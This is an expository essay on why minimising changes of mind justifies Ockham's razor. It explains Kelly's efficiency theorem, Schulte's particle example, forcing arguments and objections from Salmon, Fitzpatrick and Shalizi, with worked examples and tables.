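# Why minimising changes of mind can favour simpler hypotheses, and what a limit on such changes adds

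## What is puzzling about preferring simple hypotheses?

Ockham's razor is the principle that, among hypotheses compatible with the evidence, an inquirer should prefer the simplest. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century theologian and logician who advised admitting as few entities as possible into theology and metaphysics. Scientists and statisticians use the principle far more broadly, and by a simple hypothesis they may mean one with fewer causes, fewer adjustable constants or fewer ad hoc exceptions. For example, someone whose measurements fall along a straight line will normally report a straight line, even though the measurements, within their margins of error, also fit a curve that bends too slightly for the instruments to detect.

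Few people object to preferring simple hypotheses, but it is much harder to say why this habit should lead to true conclusions. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity in scientific theories*, finds it easy to see why simple theories have aesthetic and practical appeal, but puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, presents the puzzle as a dilemma like the one in Plato's *Meno*. If we already know that the truth is simple, we don't need Ockham's razor, and if we don't know, it is unclear what entitles us to assume it. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), Kelly compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer with no mercury in it. A working thermometer is informative because its reading changes with the temperature, whereas a fixed preference for simplicity gives the answer "simple" whatever the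 truth is.

Several quick answers to why we should prefer simple theories fail. Simple theories are easier to test and tend to explain more, and philosophers have often given these virtues as the reason to prefer them. But if the truth is complex, it lacks those virtues, and Kelly calls it wishful thinking to infer that the truth must have them. Leibniz appealed to the Creator's taste for elegance. Some more recent writers argue that evolution tuned our sense of simplicity to the world. But selection could hardly have tuned it to questions our ancestors never faced, and assuming that it carries over to them already relies on Occam's razor. Other defences start from prior probabilities or predictive accuracy. More recently, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the mathematics of machine learning to justify trading some fit to the data for simplicity, without assuming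 that the truth is simple.

### One inquirer and one particle

Part of the trouble is that "helping to find the truth" is vague, and it is easier to be exact about a very small question. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Oliver Schulte (2001) imagines a physicist who wants to know whether a certain particle exists. She runs an endless series of experiments, with bigger accelerators and finer detectors. Schulte grants her two generous assumptions. If an experiment registers the particle, then the particle exists. And if the particle exists, some experiment will eventually register it, though she doesn't know by when.

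A single detection proves that the particle exists, but no number of failures proves that it does not, since the next experiment may always succeed. This is a simple case of David Hume's problem of induction, because a general claim such as "no experiment will ever find it" goes beyond any finite number of observations.

In learning theory, a method is a rule that fixes what an inquirer says after every finite run of results. She may say that the particle exists, say that it does not, or suspend judgement. One natural method is to say "no particle" until a detection and "particle" ever after. Ockham's razor recommends this method here if the simpler answer is the one that posits fewer things. The strict form of the razor in Kelly's work forbids any answer except the uniquely simplest one compatible with the evidence, but it always allows her to suspend judgement.

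Learning theorists first want a method to converge. A method converges if, in every world that the background assumptions allow, whoever follows it eventually gives the true answer and never abandons it. The natural method converges, because she is right from the first day if there is no particle and from the day of the first detection if there is one. A believer who goes on affirming the particle however many times detection fails does not have a convergent method, because in a world without the particle he is wrong forever.

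More surprisingly, a cautious skeptic who says nothing until the evidence proves an answer also fails. If the particle exists, she will eventually answer, but otherwise she will suspend judgement forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the same case with an ornithologist who asks whether all ravens are black. It notes that the skeptic breaks no rule of rationality and is right that the next raven could be white. But if all ravens are black, her policy never answers the question, and anyone who wants an answer has to take the risk of generalising.

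Convergence is a modest standard in that it comes with no signal that the method has reached the truth. In the world without the particle, the physicist who follows the natural method has the right answer all along but never knows it. Learning theorists like to quote William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The physicist can be certain that her method will settle on the truth and still be uncertain whether today's answer is the one it will settle on.

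So she must be ready to take answers back. She changes her mind when she drops an answer she has already given, whether she replaces it with another answer or suspends judgement. Kelly usually calls this a retraction. If she has said "no particle" for 411 experiments and the 412th detects one, she changes her mind once. If she starts with "particle", suspends judgement after a long run of failures to detect one, and later says "no particle", that also counts as one mind change, because she drops an answer only when she suspends judgement. Kelly defends counting this way on the ground that withdrawing a theory is painful, whereas publishing one is a joy.

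### Long-run success and Salmon's objection

The idea of judging a rule of inference by where it leads in the long run owes most to Hans Reichenbach. He was concerned with frequencies, such as the proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses, and defended the straight rule, which takes the proportion observed so far as the estimate of the long-run proportion. He argued that if the observed proportion approaches a limit, the rule's estimates approach it too. He did not claim that the rule would be right after any particular number of tosses, or even that such a limit exists. According to Hacking, in *Salmon's Vindication*, Reichenbach counted a rule for making estimates as sensible only if it was convergent. Reichenbach thought that this solved Hume's problem, but Salmon concedes in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that most other philosophers remained unpersuaded.

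Hilary Putnam, who had studied with Reichenbach, extended the idea beyond frequencies. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam 1965), a paper in mathematical logic, he relaxed the notion of a decision procedure. An ordinary procedure for deciding whether a number belongs to some set computes for a while, prints "yes" or "no" and stops. Putnam let the machine change its answer any finite number of times, provided that the last answer is correct. He also dropped the requirement that anyone be able to tell which answer is the last. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, but, in Putnam's words, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". He called sets of this kind decidable by "empirical" means, and the parallel with the physicist is close. E. Mark Gold published a paper on limiting recursion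 in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and two years later applied the idea to language. In his model, a learner hears sentences one by one, guesses the language after each, and succeeds if, after some finite time, every guess is the same and correct. Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of such problems, grew from this work.

Putnam added a refinement that proved important for simplicity. He wrote that it is "obviously better" to know that the machine never changes its mind more than some fixed number of times, whatever the input. He used that number to classify problems.

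Wesley Salmon wrote his doctoral thesis under Reichenbach and spent years trying to repair the vindication of induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* recounts. He also raised an objection to Reichenbach's programme, which Kelly and Schulte both trace to Salmon's *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1967): convergence places no restriction on what anyone says in the short run. For example, a rule could put the proportion of heads at nine tenths for the first million tosses, whatever the coin does, and follow the straight rule from then on. Its estimates would have exactly the same limit as the straight rule's. Similarly, a physicist could announce that the particle exists, hold to this through a thousand failed experiments, and only then switch to the natural method. Her method would converge even if she held out through a million failed experiments.

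This is a problem for any defence of simplicity that relies on convergence alone. An inquirer who starts with a bias towards simple theories will provably reach the truth, because the evidence eventually overrides the bias. But the evidence would override nearly any other bias in the same way. Kelly compares concluding that the bias helps to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

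According to Schulte, Salmon concluded that the appeal to long-run success needs a supplement of pure norms of inductive rationality, such as Bayesian ones. Schulte and Kelly thought Salmon gave up too early. An inquirer can want to reach the truth with few reversals on the way, as well as eventually, and that goal affects what she says today. Learning theorists, including Kelly in a 1996 book, had used the count of mind changes from Putnam's paper to rank problems by difficulty. Schulte and Kelly used it to rank methods for a single problem. Schulte developed the approach in a doctoral thesis and in articles from 1999 on. Kelly began extending it in 2000, at first with an intricate theory that counted mind changes by infinite ordinal numbers and did not apply to standard cases of choosing between statistical models. Kelly recalls thinking of the simpler version on a trip to Niagara Falls,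 after getting lost and asking for directions.

### Choosing among methods that all succeed

Kelly supports the move from convergence to efficiency with a precedent from computing. If one program can solve a problem, infinitely many can, and most of them are very wasteful. Computer scientists choose among them by comparing the resources they use, rather than treating the choice as a matter of taste.

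The rest of this report relies on worst-case evaluation, which means finding the most work each procedure can require on inputs of a given size and preferring the procedure with the lowest maximum. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, can both put 1,000 names in alphabetical order. Insertion sort takes the names one at a time and moves each back past those that belong after it. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same procedure and interleaves the results. If the names are already in order, insertion sort needs only 999 comparisons and merge sort about 5,000. If they are in reverse order, insertion sort needs 499,500, whereas merge sort never needs more than about 9,000 on any list. A programmer who doesn't know what order the names will be in therefore has a good reason to choose merge sort, even though it needs more comparisons on some lists.

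The physicist who announces the particle before anyone has found it may be lucky too, since the detection might come tomorrow. A worst-case comparison does not count this in her favour. It compares methods by the most times each could make her change her mind in any world her assumptions allow. She doesn't need to estimate how probable the particle is. This is a large part of the appeal, because an argument that started by making the simple answer more probable would rely on the assumption in dispute.

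Schulte shows that comparing methods world by world, which may seem less pessimistic than comparing their worst cases, leads to skepticism. By this standard, a better method does at least as well as its rivals in every world and better in some. Suppose the physicist suspends judgement for 1,000 experiments and then says "no particle". Waiting for one more experiment would save her a mind change if that experiment were the first to find the particle, and would leave the count unchanged in every other world. So waiting for 1,001 is better, but waiting for 1,002 is better still, and an inquirer who keeps following this argument never answers. Schulte proves more generally that a convergent method can pass the world-by-world test only where the evidence is bound to settle the question eventually by itself, and such cases pose no problem of induction. Worst-case comparison gives the physicist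 no reason to keep waiting. Her worst case is one mind change whether she waits for 1,000 experiments or 1,001, because the particle may still turn up after she has committed herself.

Convergence also has to come before efficiency, because a method can avoid all mind changes by never giving an answer, or by giving one answer and ignoring the evidence. Efficiency is therefore a standard for choosing among convergent methods, much as speed is a standard for choosing among programs that give correct output.

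Kelly explains how Ockham's razor might help by comparing it to advice given to a lost traveller. A resident of a small town sends every stranger who asks the way home to the highway entrance, without knowing where any of them live. Her advice does not vary with the destination, so it carries no information about it in the sense that a thermometer reading carries information about temperature. The advice may even send travellers the wrong way at first, as with the drivers Kelly (2004) mentions who must backtrack a few blocks to reach the freeway. It is still good advice if those who ignore it end up having to turn round and come back. On this view, Ockham's razor keeps an inquirer on what Kelly calls "the straightest possible path to the truth", though new discoveries may make some turns unavoidable.

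The simplest answer is comparable to an entrance ramp only if an inquirer who starts from a more complex answer risks a reversal that she could have avoided by starting from the simplest. This claim needs an argument, which the analogy with road travel does not supply. Even a successful argument would not show that the simplest hypothesis is true or even probable, just as the resident can direct the traveller without knowing where the traveller lives.

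## Why does starting with a complex answer risk an extra change of mind?

### One change or two

Schulte's physicist changes her mind at most once if she follows the natural method and says "no particle" until an experiment detects one. Suppose she instead starts with "the particle exists", and experiments keep failing to find it. If her method is convergent, she must eventually switch to "no particle", whether after 50 failures or 50,000. A better detector may then find the particle, and she would have to change her mind a second time. Schulte concludes that an inquirer who wants to converge while minimising the worst-case number of mind changes should not start by believing in the particle.

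Bad luck cannot force a follower of the natural method to switch from "no particle" to "particle" and back again. Switching back would require a detection that later turned out to be false, and Schulte assumes that there are none. A world with the particle can look like a world without it for any length of time, but once an experiment has found the particle, a world without it is permanently ruled out.

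Minimising mind changes doesn't require the physicist to say "no particle" straight away, since waiting also leaves her worst case at one. To get an immediate answer, Schulte adds a speed test, which a method passes if no other convergent method settles on the truth at least as early in every world and earlier in some. A physicist who suspends judgement for 1,000 experiments fails this test, because saying "no particle" from the start would have let her settle sooner in the world without the particle and no later in any other. Speed alone wouldn't favour the simple answer, though, because a physicist who starts with "the particle exists" is right from the first day in every world where the particle is detected before she gives up that answer. Schulte proves that the natural method is the only one that is convergent, passes the speed test and has the lowest worst-case number of mind changes.

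Under this result, inquirers shouldn't posit things that they could observe but haven't. He notes that it doesn't cover particles that no experiment could ever register. In his work on particle reactions, the same aims sometimes require a theorist to posit hidden particles.

### From one particle to many effects

Most scientific questions have more than two possible answers, and Kelly extends the argument to a problem with infinitely many. His leading example is fitting a curve to increasingly precise measurements, each of which confines the curve to an interval at one point. If a flat line passes through all the intervals so far, some very slightly tilted line does too, because finitely many intervals always leave a little room. If the true line is tilted, the intervals will eventually become narrow enough to rule out every flat line. If it is flat, that will never happen. No fixed amount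 of data is guaranteed to reveal a tilt, since the slope may be arbitrarily small. Once the data have ruled out every flat line, the same uncertainty arises between straight lines and slightly bent curves, because the data can still fit both.

Kelly calls data that reveal the tilt, or later the bend, an effect. In general, an effect is a finding that bears on the question, never appears if it isn't real, may appear arbitrarily late if it is real, and is never lost once found.

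In what Kelly calls the effect-accounting problem, there is a list of possible effects, which may be infinitely long, but only finitely many of them are real. At each stage, a laboratory reports all the effects found so far. The inquirer has to say which effects will ever appear. She may answer with any finite set of effects, including the empty set, or suspend judgement. The simplest answer compatible with a report is that the effects found so far are all there will ever be. (Kelly also has a general definition of simplicity, which agrees with this one here.)

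Suppose two agronomists want to know which trace elements in the soil affect wheat yield. Their trials never give a false positive, but they may miss an element with a tiny influence until the trials are very large. The only real effects are *a*, the effect of zinc, and *b*, the effect of boron. Ruth follows a simple-first method, which is convergent, obeys Ockham's razor, and is what Kelly calls stalwart (she keeps the simplest answer for as long as it remains the simplest). Tom has a hunch about zinc and starts with {*a*}. After giving up the hunch, he answers as Ruth does. In the table, the answer "none" means that no effect will ever appear.

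| Reports | Effects found so far | Ruth's answer | Ruth's mind changes | Tom's answer | Tom's mind changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | none | none | 0 | {*a*} | 0 |
| 21–30 | none | none | 0 | none | 1 |
| 31–40 | *a* | {*a*} | 1 | {*a*} | 2 |
| 41 onwards | *a*, *b* | {*a*, *b*} | 2 | {*a*, *b*} | 3 |

Both agronomists end up with the true answer. Tom changes his mind an extra time because he starts with an answer that he abandons at the 21st report and returns to at the 31st.

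### Why Tom has to give up his first answer

No amount of patience would protect Tom from an extra change of mind in every possible world. Waiting for ten more reports would have been enough in this one, because the effect of zinc then appeared, but in another world it might appear only after he had stopped waiting.

Any convergent method that leads Tom to answer {*a*} before the trials have found anything must also lead him to drop {*a*} if the trials keep finding nothing. His assumptions allow a world in which the trials never find anything. The true answer in that world is "none", and a convergent method must reach it after some finite number of reports. In the table, Tom drops {*a*} after 20 empty reports, but with another convergent method it might take 20,000.

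But those empty reports don't establish that he is in the world where no effect ever appears. He would have received the same ones if zinc did matter but its effect had been too small to notice so far. A method's answer depends only on the reports, so if Tom drops {*a*} after 20 empty reports in the world where no effect ever appears, he also drops it after 20 empty reports in a world where zinc's effect appears in the 31st.

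The same steps then repeat. Once Tom has said "none", suppose only the effect of zinc appears. Zinc may be the only element that matters, and if so, he must eventually answer {*a*}. When he does, suppose the effect of boron appears. He must eventually answer {*a*, *b*}, because there may be nothing more to find. Kelly calls this forcing. The evidence arrives in such an order and with such delays that anyone with a convergent method has to give certain answers one after another.

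Evidence can force every convergent inquirer, including Ruth, through "none", {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, in that order, by the same steps with Tom's first answer left out. Someone who tries to guess ahead of the evidence may give other answers in between, but those only add to the count. So no convergent method can guarantee fewer than two mind changes in worlds with exactly two effects. Tom can need three, but Ruth never needs more than two, because she drops an answer only when a new effect has refuted it.

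Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, use the general form of this argument to explain how an inquirer can do worse by choosing a complex theory even when that theory is true. Suppose Tom had opened with {*a*, *b*}, the right answer. If the effects are slow to appear, he has to retreat to "none" and then return through {*a*} to {*a*, *b*}, which again makes three mind changes. With *n* effects, he makes *n* + 1 changes to Ruth's *n*. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call the detour "a needless, epistemic loop". They also show that it can be long, because each new effect may not appear until the inquirer has kept his latest answer for as many stages as you like. After his retreat, Tom might say "none" for years in a world without effects, and for just as long in a world with two, where that answer is wrong.

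The argument also applies to a researcher who has already changed her mind. In an earlier paper, Kelly describes a researcher who is counting the particles that a device emits and knows only that the total is finite. She has seen two particles and retracted two published reports, and she tries to avoid a third retraction by jumping to "three". No third particle appears, so she eventually has to go back to "two". After that, she still faces a change of mind for every further particle, just like a colleague who had stayed at "two". A bigger jump also adds one extra change of mind. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an online forum post, gives the example of a scientist who has seen 254 kinds of particle and announces 256. If there really are 256, she can be made to answer 256, 254, 255 and then 256, which is three changes of mind where two would have been enough.

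One commenter under that post objects that the rules, together with a nature that always does its worst, seem designed to make Ockham's razor come out best. Writers on the subject encourage this reading, since they like to describe inquiry as a game in which nature plays against science. But the argument works without an opponent, as long as the inquirer's assumptions allow a world in which the effects happen to arrive at the awkward moments. The assumptions always allow such a world if effects can be arbitrarily late. Part of the objection remains, because Kelly compares methods by their worst cases, and that comparison won't persuade a reader who doesn't care about worst cases.

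The argument depends mainly on the assumption that effects can appear arbitrarily late. If the physicist knew that the particle, if it exists, would show up within 100 experiments, she could say "the particle exists" until the hundredth failure and "no particle" afterwards. She would change her mind at most once, which is no worse than the physicist who starts with the simple answer. She could do better by suspending judgement until the hundredth result, because she would then never change her mind. With a deadline, counting mind changes would therefore give her a reason to wait, but no reason to prefer the simple answer.

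Forcing also explains why Kelly assumes that only finitely many effects are real. If infinitely many effects could be real, a new one might appear each time the inquirer settled on a finite set, and she would keep changing her mind forever. No method would then converge in every world, a result that Kelly credits to Gold.

### Does it help to suspend judgement?

A skeptic who gives no answer until the evidence proves one avoids the extra mind change that Tom makes by giving a wrong answer early, but she can fail to converge to the right answer. In the particle problem, she fails only if there is no particle. In effect accounting with an endless list of possible effects, she fails in every world. One more effect could always turn up, whatever the trials have found, so the evidence never proves any answer, and she makes no mind changes only because she never gives one.

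Suspending judgement for a while is compatible with convergence and can avoid mind changes in some worlds. If Ruth had said nothing for the first 40 reports, she could have answered {*a*, *b*} at the 41st and never changed her mind. But her worst case would be the same as before. However long she waits before each answer, the first effect may appear only after she has answered "none", and the second only after she has changed her answer to include the first.

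Tom can't avoid the extra change of mind by suspending judgement between answers. Suppose he drops {*a*}, suspends judgement for a time, and says "none" only when he feels sure. Dropping {*a*} already counts as a change of mind, and the pause doesn't add another. If no effect appears, he must still say "none" eventually in order to converge. He can also pause before returning to {*a*} and before moving to {*a*, *b*}, but the worst case is still three changes of mind.

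Suspending judgement can even add to the number of mind changes. Suppose that Ruth says "none" for 20 reports, then suspends judgement at the 21st although the trials have found nothing new. Dropping her answer counts as one mind change. If nothing turns up, she has to return to "none", and the two effects can then lead to two more changes. She ends with three, like Tom, without ever having given an answer more complex than the evidence required. Ockham's razor alone doesn't forbid this, because it always permits suspending judgement, so a simple-first method has to be stalwart as well.

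### When the complex guess is lucky

In some worlds, a complex first answer leads to fewer changes of mind than a simple one. If the effect of zinc had appeared with the 15th report instead of the 31st, Tom would still have been saying {*a*}. He would have changed his mind once, when the effect of boron appeared, and Ruth twice. If boron had made no difference to the yield, he would not have changed his mind at all, and Ruth would have changed hers once. Kelly grants that someone who anticipates an effect may see it confirmed at once and avoid a change of mind that a follower of Ockham's razor has to make.

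Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham’s Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, makes the same point with an example that Schulte adapted from Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. One scientist says that all emeralds are green, while another says that those first examined from 2050 on will be blue. If the second scientist is right, she never changes her mind, and her colleague must change once, in 2050. But if green emeralds keep turning up after 2050, she must at some point conclude that all emeralds are green, and a blue one could still appear after that, forcing her to change her mind a second time. Her colleague never needs more than one change. Fitzpatrick criticises other parts of Kelly's case, but he reads this part as Kelly intends it, as a claim about the most changes of mind each policy can require of someone who doesn't know which world she is in. This worst-case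 comparison doesn't establish how probable it is that a guess like hers will be right.

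## What exactly does the efficiency theorem prove?

In a world with two effects, Ruth never needs more than two changes of mind, and Tom may need three. This doesn't show that Ruth's method is the best available, because another method might accept an extra change of mind in worlds with few effects and avoid several in worlds with many. The comparison also ignores other things an inquirer may care about, such as how often she is wrong. Kelly addressed both points in 2007 by proving that, for effect accounting, the simple-first methods are exactly the efficient ones. Anyone who departs from these methods has an alternative at that moment with a better worst case, however many effects are still to come.

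Kelly has to define efficiency separately because it doesn't follow from convergence. For example, *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) identifies the exact conditions under which a predictor is guaranteed to eventually stop making errors, but acknowledges that its theorem neither fixes a notion of simplicity nor minimises revisions. Deriving Ockham's razor from long-run success requires deciding which drawbacks of a method count and how to compare them.

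### The costs

Kelly considers how many false answers an inquirer gives before she settles on the truth, how many times she changes her mind, and how late each change comes. Suspending judgement doesn't count as a false answer. He includes lateness because he sees no point in "living a lie" longer than necessary, and because an inquirer may build further conclusions on an answer she will later have to drop.

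In the world where zinc's effect appears in the 31st report and boron's in the 41st, Ruth and Tom each give 40 false answers. Ruth changes her mind at reports 31 and 41, while Tom changes his at reports 21, 31 and 41. Kelly compares such records without weighing false answers against mind changes. One record is at least as good as another if it contains no more false answers and you can pair each of its mind changes, in order, with a different one in the other record that comes at the same time or later. Ruth's two changes pair with Tom's last two, leaving his change at report 21 unmatched, so her record is better.

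The pairing avoids an odd result. If we simply compared first change with first and second with second, Tom would seem to be ahead in one respect, because his first change came ten reports before hers. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson use a similar example to argue that such a comparison should ignore extra changes of mind, so that nobody gets credit for making one early.

### Why Kelly sorts worlds into classes

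With the costs settled, the next problem is which worlds to compare. Ruth doesn't do better than Tom in every world, since his guess about zinc may be lucky. Nor does she have a better overall worst case if the list of possible effects is endless. The evidence can force five changes of mind from her in a world with five effects and 5,000 in a world with 5,000, and it can do the same to anyone else with a convergent method. The overall worst case is therefore infinite for all of them, at every stage of inquiry, and can't separate good methods from bad ones. (If only three trace elements could matter, Ruth's overall worst case would be three changes and Tom's four, and that single comparison would be enough.)

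Sorting programs raise the same difficulty, since a longer list can always take longer, and this is why computer scientists compare worst cases among lists of the same length. An inquirer's reports never stop coming, so Kelly can't sort worlds by length. He sorts them by complexity, which in effect accounting is the number of effects still to come. If *S*(*w*) is the set of effects that ever appear in world *w*, and *S*(*e*) is the set that the evidence *e* has already revealed, then the complexity of *w* given *e* is

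|*S*(*w*)| − |*S*(*e*)|,

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. Class *n* contains every world that is compatible with the evidence and has complexity *n*.

Before the trials begin, class 2 contains every world with exactly two effects, whatever they are and whenever they appear. A world in which only zinc and boron have effects is one example. Once the trials have revealed the effect of zinc, that world belongs to class 1. Class 0 always contains the worlds in which no further effects will appear.

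A method's worst-case cost in a class is the lowest ceiling that holds in every world in that class. Parts of the ceiling may be infinite. At the start of the trials, for example, Ruth's ceiling in class 2 is two mind changes, but there is no limit on how late they may come or how many false answers she may give first.

### Three conditions that turn out to be equivalent

Kelly compares a method only with convergent methods that would have given the same answers up to now, since nobody can alter the past. To show what would go wrong otherwise, he imagines in his 2005 draft a researcher who falls asleep while counting particles and misses one, so she skips a change of mind that an alert colleague has to make. Later she adopts an answer that goes beyond the evidence and has to retract it. Judged from the moment she adopted that answer, she wasted a change of mind, but her total is no higher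 than her colleague's because she skipped one earlier. Kelly compares her to employees who justify waste by pointing to money they had set aside earlier.

Given the evidence so far, a convergent method is efficient if its worst-case costs in every class are at least as good as those of every convergent method that gave the same past answers. It is strongly beaten if a single such rival has strictly better worst-case costs in every class that contains a world. On his university homepage, Kevin T. Kelly describes a procedure as justified by the "demonstrable, negative fact that no other method could do better".

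These definitions leave room for a method that is neither efficient nor strongly beaten. It might do better than its rivals when few effects remain and worse when many do. The theorem rules out such trade-offs over the course of inquiry. For any method that converges in the effect-accounting problem, and any finite body of evidence, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The method is simple-first from now on, which means that it obeys Ockham's razor and is stalwart.
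2. The method is efficient from now on.
3. The method is never strongly beaten from now on.

"From now on" covers the present evidence and any that may follow, so an inquirer who has followed a simple-first method until now can still become inefficient later. The theorem assumes that any finite set of effects may be the true one. Kelly extends it, in a somewhat weaker form, to questions where background knowledge rules some sets out.

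### The proof

Kelly proves that the first condition implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. The middle step is immediate, because a method isn't efficient if a rival with the same past does strictly better in every class. The other two steps use forcing.

Suppose an inquirer with a convergent method has just received a report, and let *S* be the set of effects found so far. The reports may now bring nothing new until she has answered *S* a million times. After each new effect, they may again bring nothing new until she has answered with the enlarged set a million times. If *n* new effects appear this way, she changes her mind at least *n* times, with at least a million reports before each of these changes, and gives at least a million false answers. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million. So in class *n*, where *n* is at least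 1, every convergent method has a worst case of at least *n* mind changes, with no limit on how late they come or on the number of false answers.

A simple-first method never exceeds this lower bound. Someone who follows it drops the simplest answer only when a new effect refutes it, so she changes her mind at most *n* times in class *n*. In class 0, *S* is true and she answers either *S* or nothing, so she gives no false answers from now on. She also has no reason to change her mind there.

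But her previous answer may not be the simplest one, either because a new effect has just refuted it or because she strayed from Ockham's razor earlier. A simple-first method then requires her to drop it now, which adds one mind change to her total in every class. Her rivals have the same past, so they start from the same answer. If the reports bring nothing new, they must also give it up, now or later, before they can settle on *S*. Their lower bound therefore rises at least as much as her upper bound, so simple-first methods are efficient in this case too.

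We still have to prove that any departure from a simple-first method is strongly beaten. Suppose first that the inquirer breaks Ockham's razor by giving some answer *A* other than *S*. A rival method is to answer, from now on, with exactly the effects found so far. In class 0, *A* is false, and she will have to drop it at some later report. The rival method produces no false answers there, and no mind changes after the present report. In class *n*, she may have to give up *A*, as Tom gave up {*a*}, before making the *n* changes that the evidence can force anyone to make.

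Suppose instead that she breaks stalwartness by dropping *S* and suspending judgement when the latest report contains nothing new. The rival method keeps answering *S*. She has already changed her mind once, and in class *n* the evidence can still force her to change it *n* more times.

The table gives the worst case from now on for an inquirer whose last answer was *S*. When effects are still to come, the number of false answers is unlimited in every row, and *n* of the mind changes may come arbitrarily late.

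| What she does now | Nothing more to find | *n* effects still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a simple-first method | no false answers, no mind changes | *n* mind changes |
| Gives an answer other than *S* | at least one false answer, at least one mind change | at least *n* + 1 mind changes |
| Suspends judgement | at least one mind change | at least *n* + 1 mind changes |

The proof uses no probabilities, and the extra mind changes appear in the worst case of every class, including those in which the truth is very complex. A cleverer method that guesses boldly may save mind changes in a particular complex world, but it can't lower the maximum number for any class of complex worlds, because each class also contains worlds in which the effects appear too late to support the guess.

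The theorem doesn't specify how long to wait before accepting the simplest answer. As in the particle problem, waiting leaves the worst case unchanged in every class.

### Why false answers reveal so little

The proof relies almost entirely on counting changes of mind. An inquirer who wants the truth presumably also minds giving false answers, but counting those separates methods only in class 0. There, a method that follows Ockham's razor gives no false answers from now on, and one that violates it gives at least one. In every other class, the worst-case number of false answers is infinite for every convergent method. Ruth says "none" 30 times before the effect of zinc appears, but she could have said it 30 million times, and a more cautious colleague would face the same worst case once she had begun to answer.

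If only false answers counted against a method, Ockham's razor would still have an advantage, but only in worlds where the simplest answer is true. A defence of the razor that relied on those worlds alone would do little to explain how a preference for simplicity could help when the truth may be complex. Stalwartness would have no advantage, because an inquirer who stops giving the simplest answer and says nothing hasn't said anything false. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call mind changes "more sensitive" than errors, because counting them reveals a disadvantage to breaking the rules in every class, but they don't regard them as more important.

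Avoiding mind changes might also conflict with avoiding errors, since the first seems to encourage dogmatism and the second endless suspension of judgement. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson accept that an inquirer may face this trade-off in some worlds, but it doesn't affect the worst cases that the theorem compares. In each class, a simple-first method has the lowest possible worst-case number of both false answers and mind changes, so the inquirer doesn't have to decide how many errors one change of mind is worth.

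### Coming back after a lapse

The costs include the timing of mind changes. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson found in 2010 that if timing is left out, the argument gives an inquirer who has departed from simplicity no reason to return to simplicity.

Suppose that Tom has answered {*a*} after the first report, and the second report is also empty. If he goes back to "none" now, he changes his mind once, and *n* effects can then force *n* more changes. The same is true if he keeps {*a*} for another 19 reports before giving it up, so the counts are equal in every class. Counting mind changes therefore gives Tom a reason not to start with {*a*}, but no reason to drop it promptly once he has. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call this an "unstable justification" for Ockham's razor.

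The same gap appears when an inquirer ignores a refutation. Suppose the effect of zinc has just appeared and Ruth goes on saying "none" for another year. She has to drop that answer eventually, so the delay adds nothing to her count of mind changes. To state a version of the theorem for mind changes alone, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore have to assume that the method never gives an answer the evidence has already ruled out. They also have to judge the method from the start of inquiry.

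Timing breaks both ties. If Tom returns at once, the change comes at the second report; if he persists, it comes at the 21st. The *n* later changes may be arbitrarily late in both cases, so returning at once is strictly better in every class. With timing included, the theorem holds from any point onward, however badly the inquirer has behaved before. Kelly considers this very important because scientists can hardly avoid breaking Ockham's razor sometimes. They may not think of the simplest answer in time, or may reject it because of an objection that later proves spurious.

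The argument now relies heavily on the claim that a change of mind is better made early than late. Economists usually discount later losses, which would suggest delaying it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reply that even a true belief isn't knowledge if true information alone could make someone give it up. Tom's answer fails this test even in a world where zinc is the only element that matters, because a long run of empty reports would make him drop it. Ruth's answer "none" passes in a world without effects, since no report in that world would make her drop it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson then argue, by what they call a "natural extension" of this idea, that an inquirer comes closer to knowledge by making her retractions early.

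The argument gives Tom a reason to be dissatisfied with {*a*}, but his position is still odd. By returning to "none" today, he guarantees a mind change that he might have avoided, since the effect of zinc could appear tomorrow. Only someone who already judges methods by their worst cases will think it worth accepting a certain mind change now to avoid a later one that may never arise.

### Do the classes favour simplicity by design?

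Kelly's standard of efficiency refers to complexity, so one may suspect that he has built the preference for simplicity into it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, is very partial to the idea that Ockham's razor is a valuable guide to inquiry. But in *Occam's Razor* (2016), an online note he was still updating in 2026, he finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. He expects these problems to be solvable rather than fundamental.

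Kelly and Mayo-Wilson defend the classes with the analogy to computing. Sorting inputs by length isn't arbitrary, they argue, because one expects longer inputs to take more computing time, and one likewise expects more complex worlds to require more mind changes. The forcing argument supports grouping worlds by this difficulty, because in class *n* the evidence can force *n* mind changes from every convergent method, including those biased towards complex answers.

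The analogy is imperfect, because a program can measure the length of its input, whereas an inquirer may never find out which class her world belongs to. She can still choose a simple-first method without knowing how many effects remain, because such methods have the best worst case in every class. If one method were best for simple worlds and another for complex ones, she would have to guess the complexity of her world before choosing, and the argument would be circular.

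The result doesn't depend on counting effects either. We could instead sort worlds by their true answers, so that those in which exactly zinc and boron matter form one class, and those in which exactly zinc and copper matter form another. The proof still works, because the effects in each class can arrive one at a time and arbitrarily late. In the zinc and boron class, Tom can need three mind changes, compared with Ruth's two. Even in the class where only zinc matters and his hunch is right, he can need two, compared with her one.

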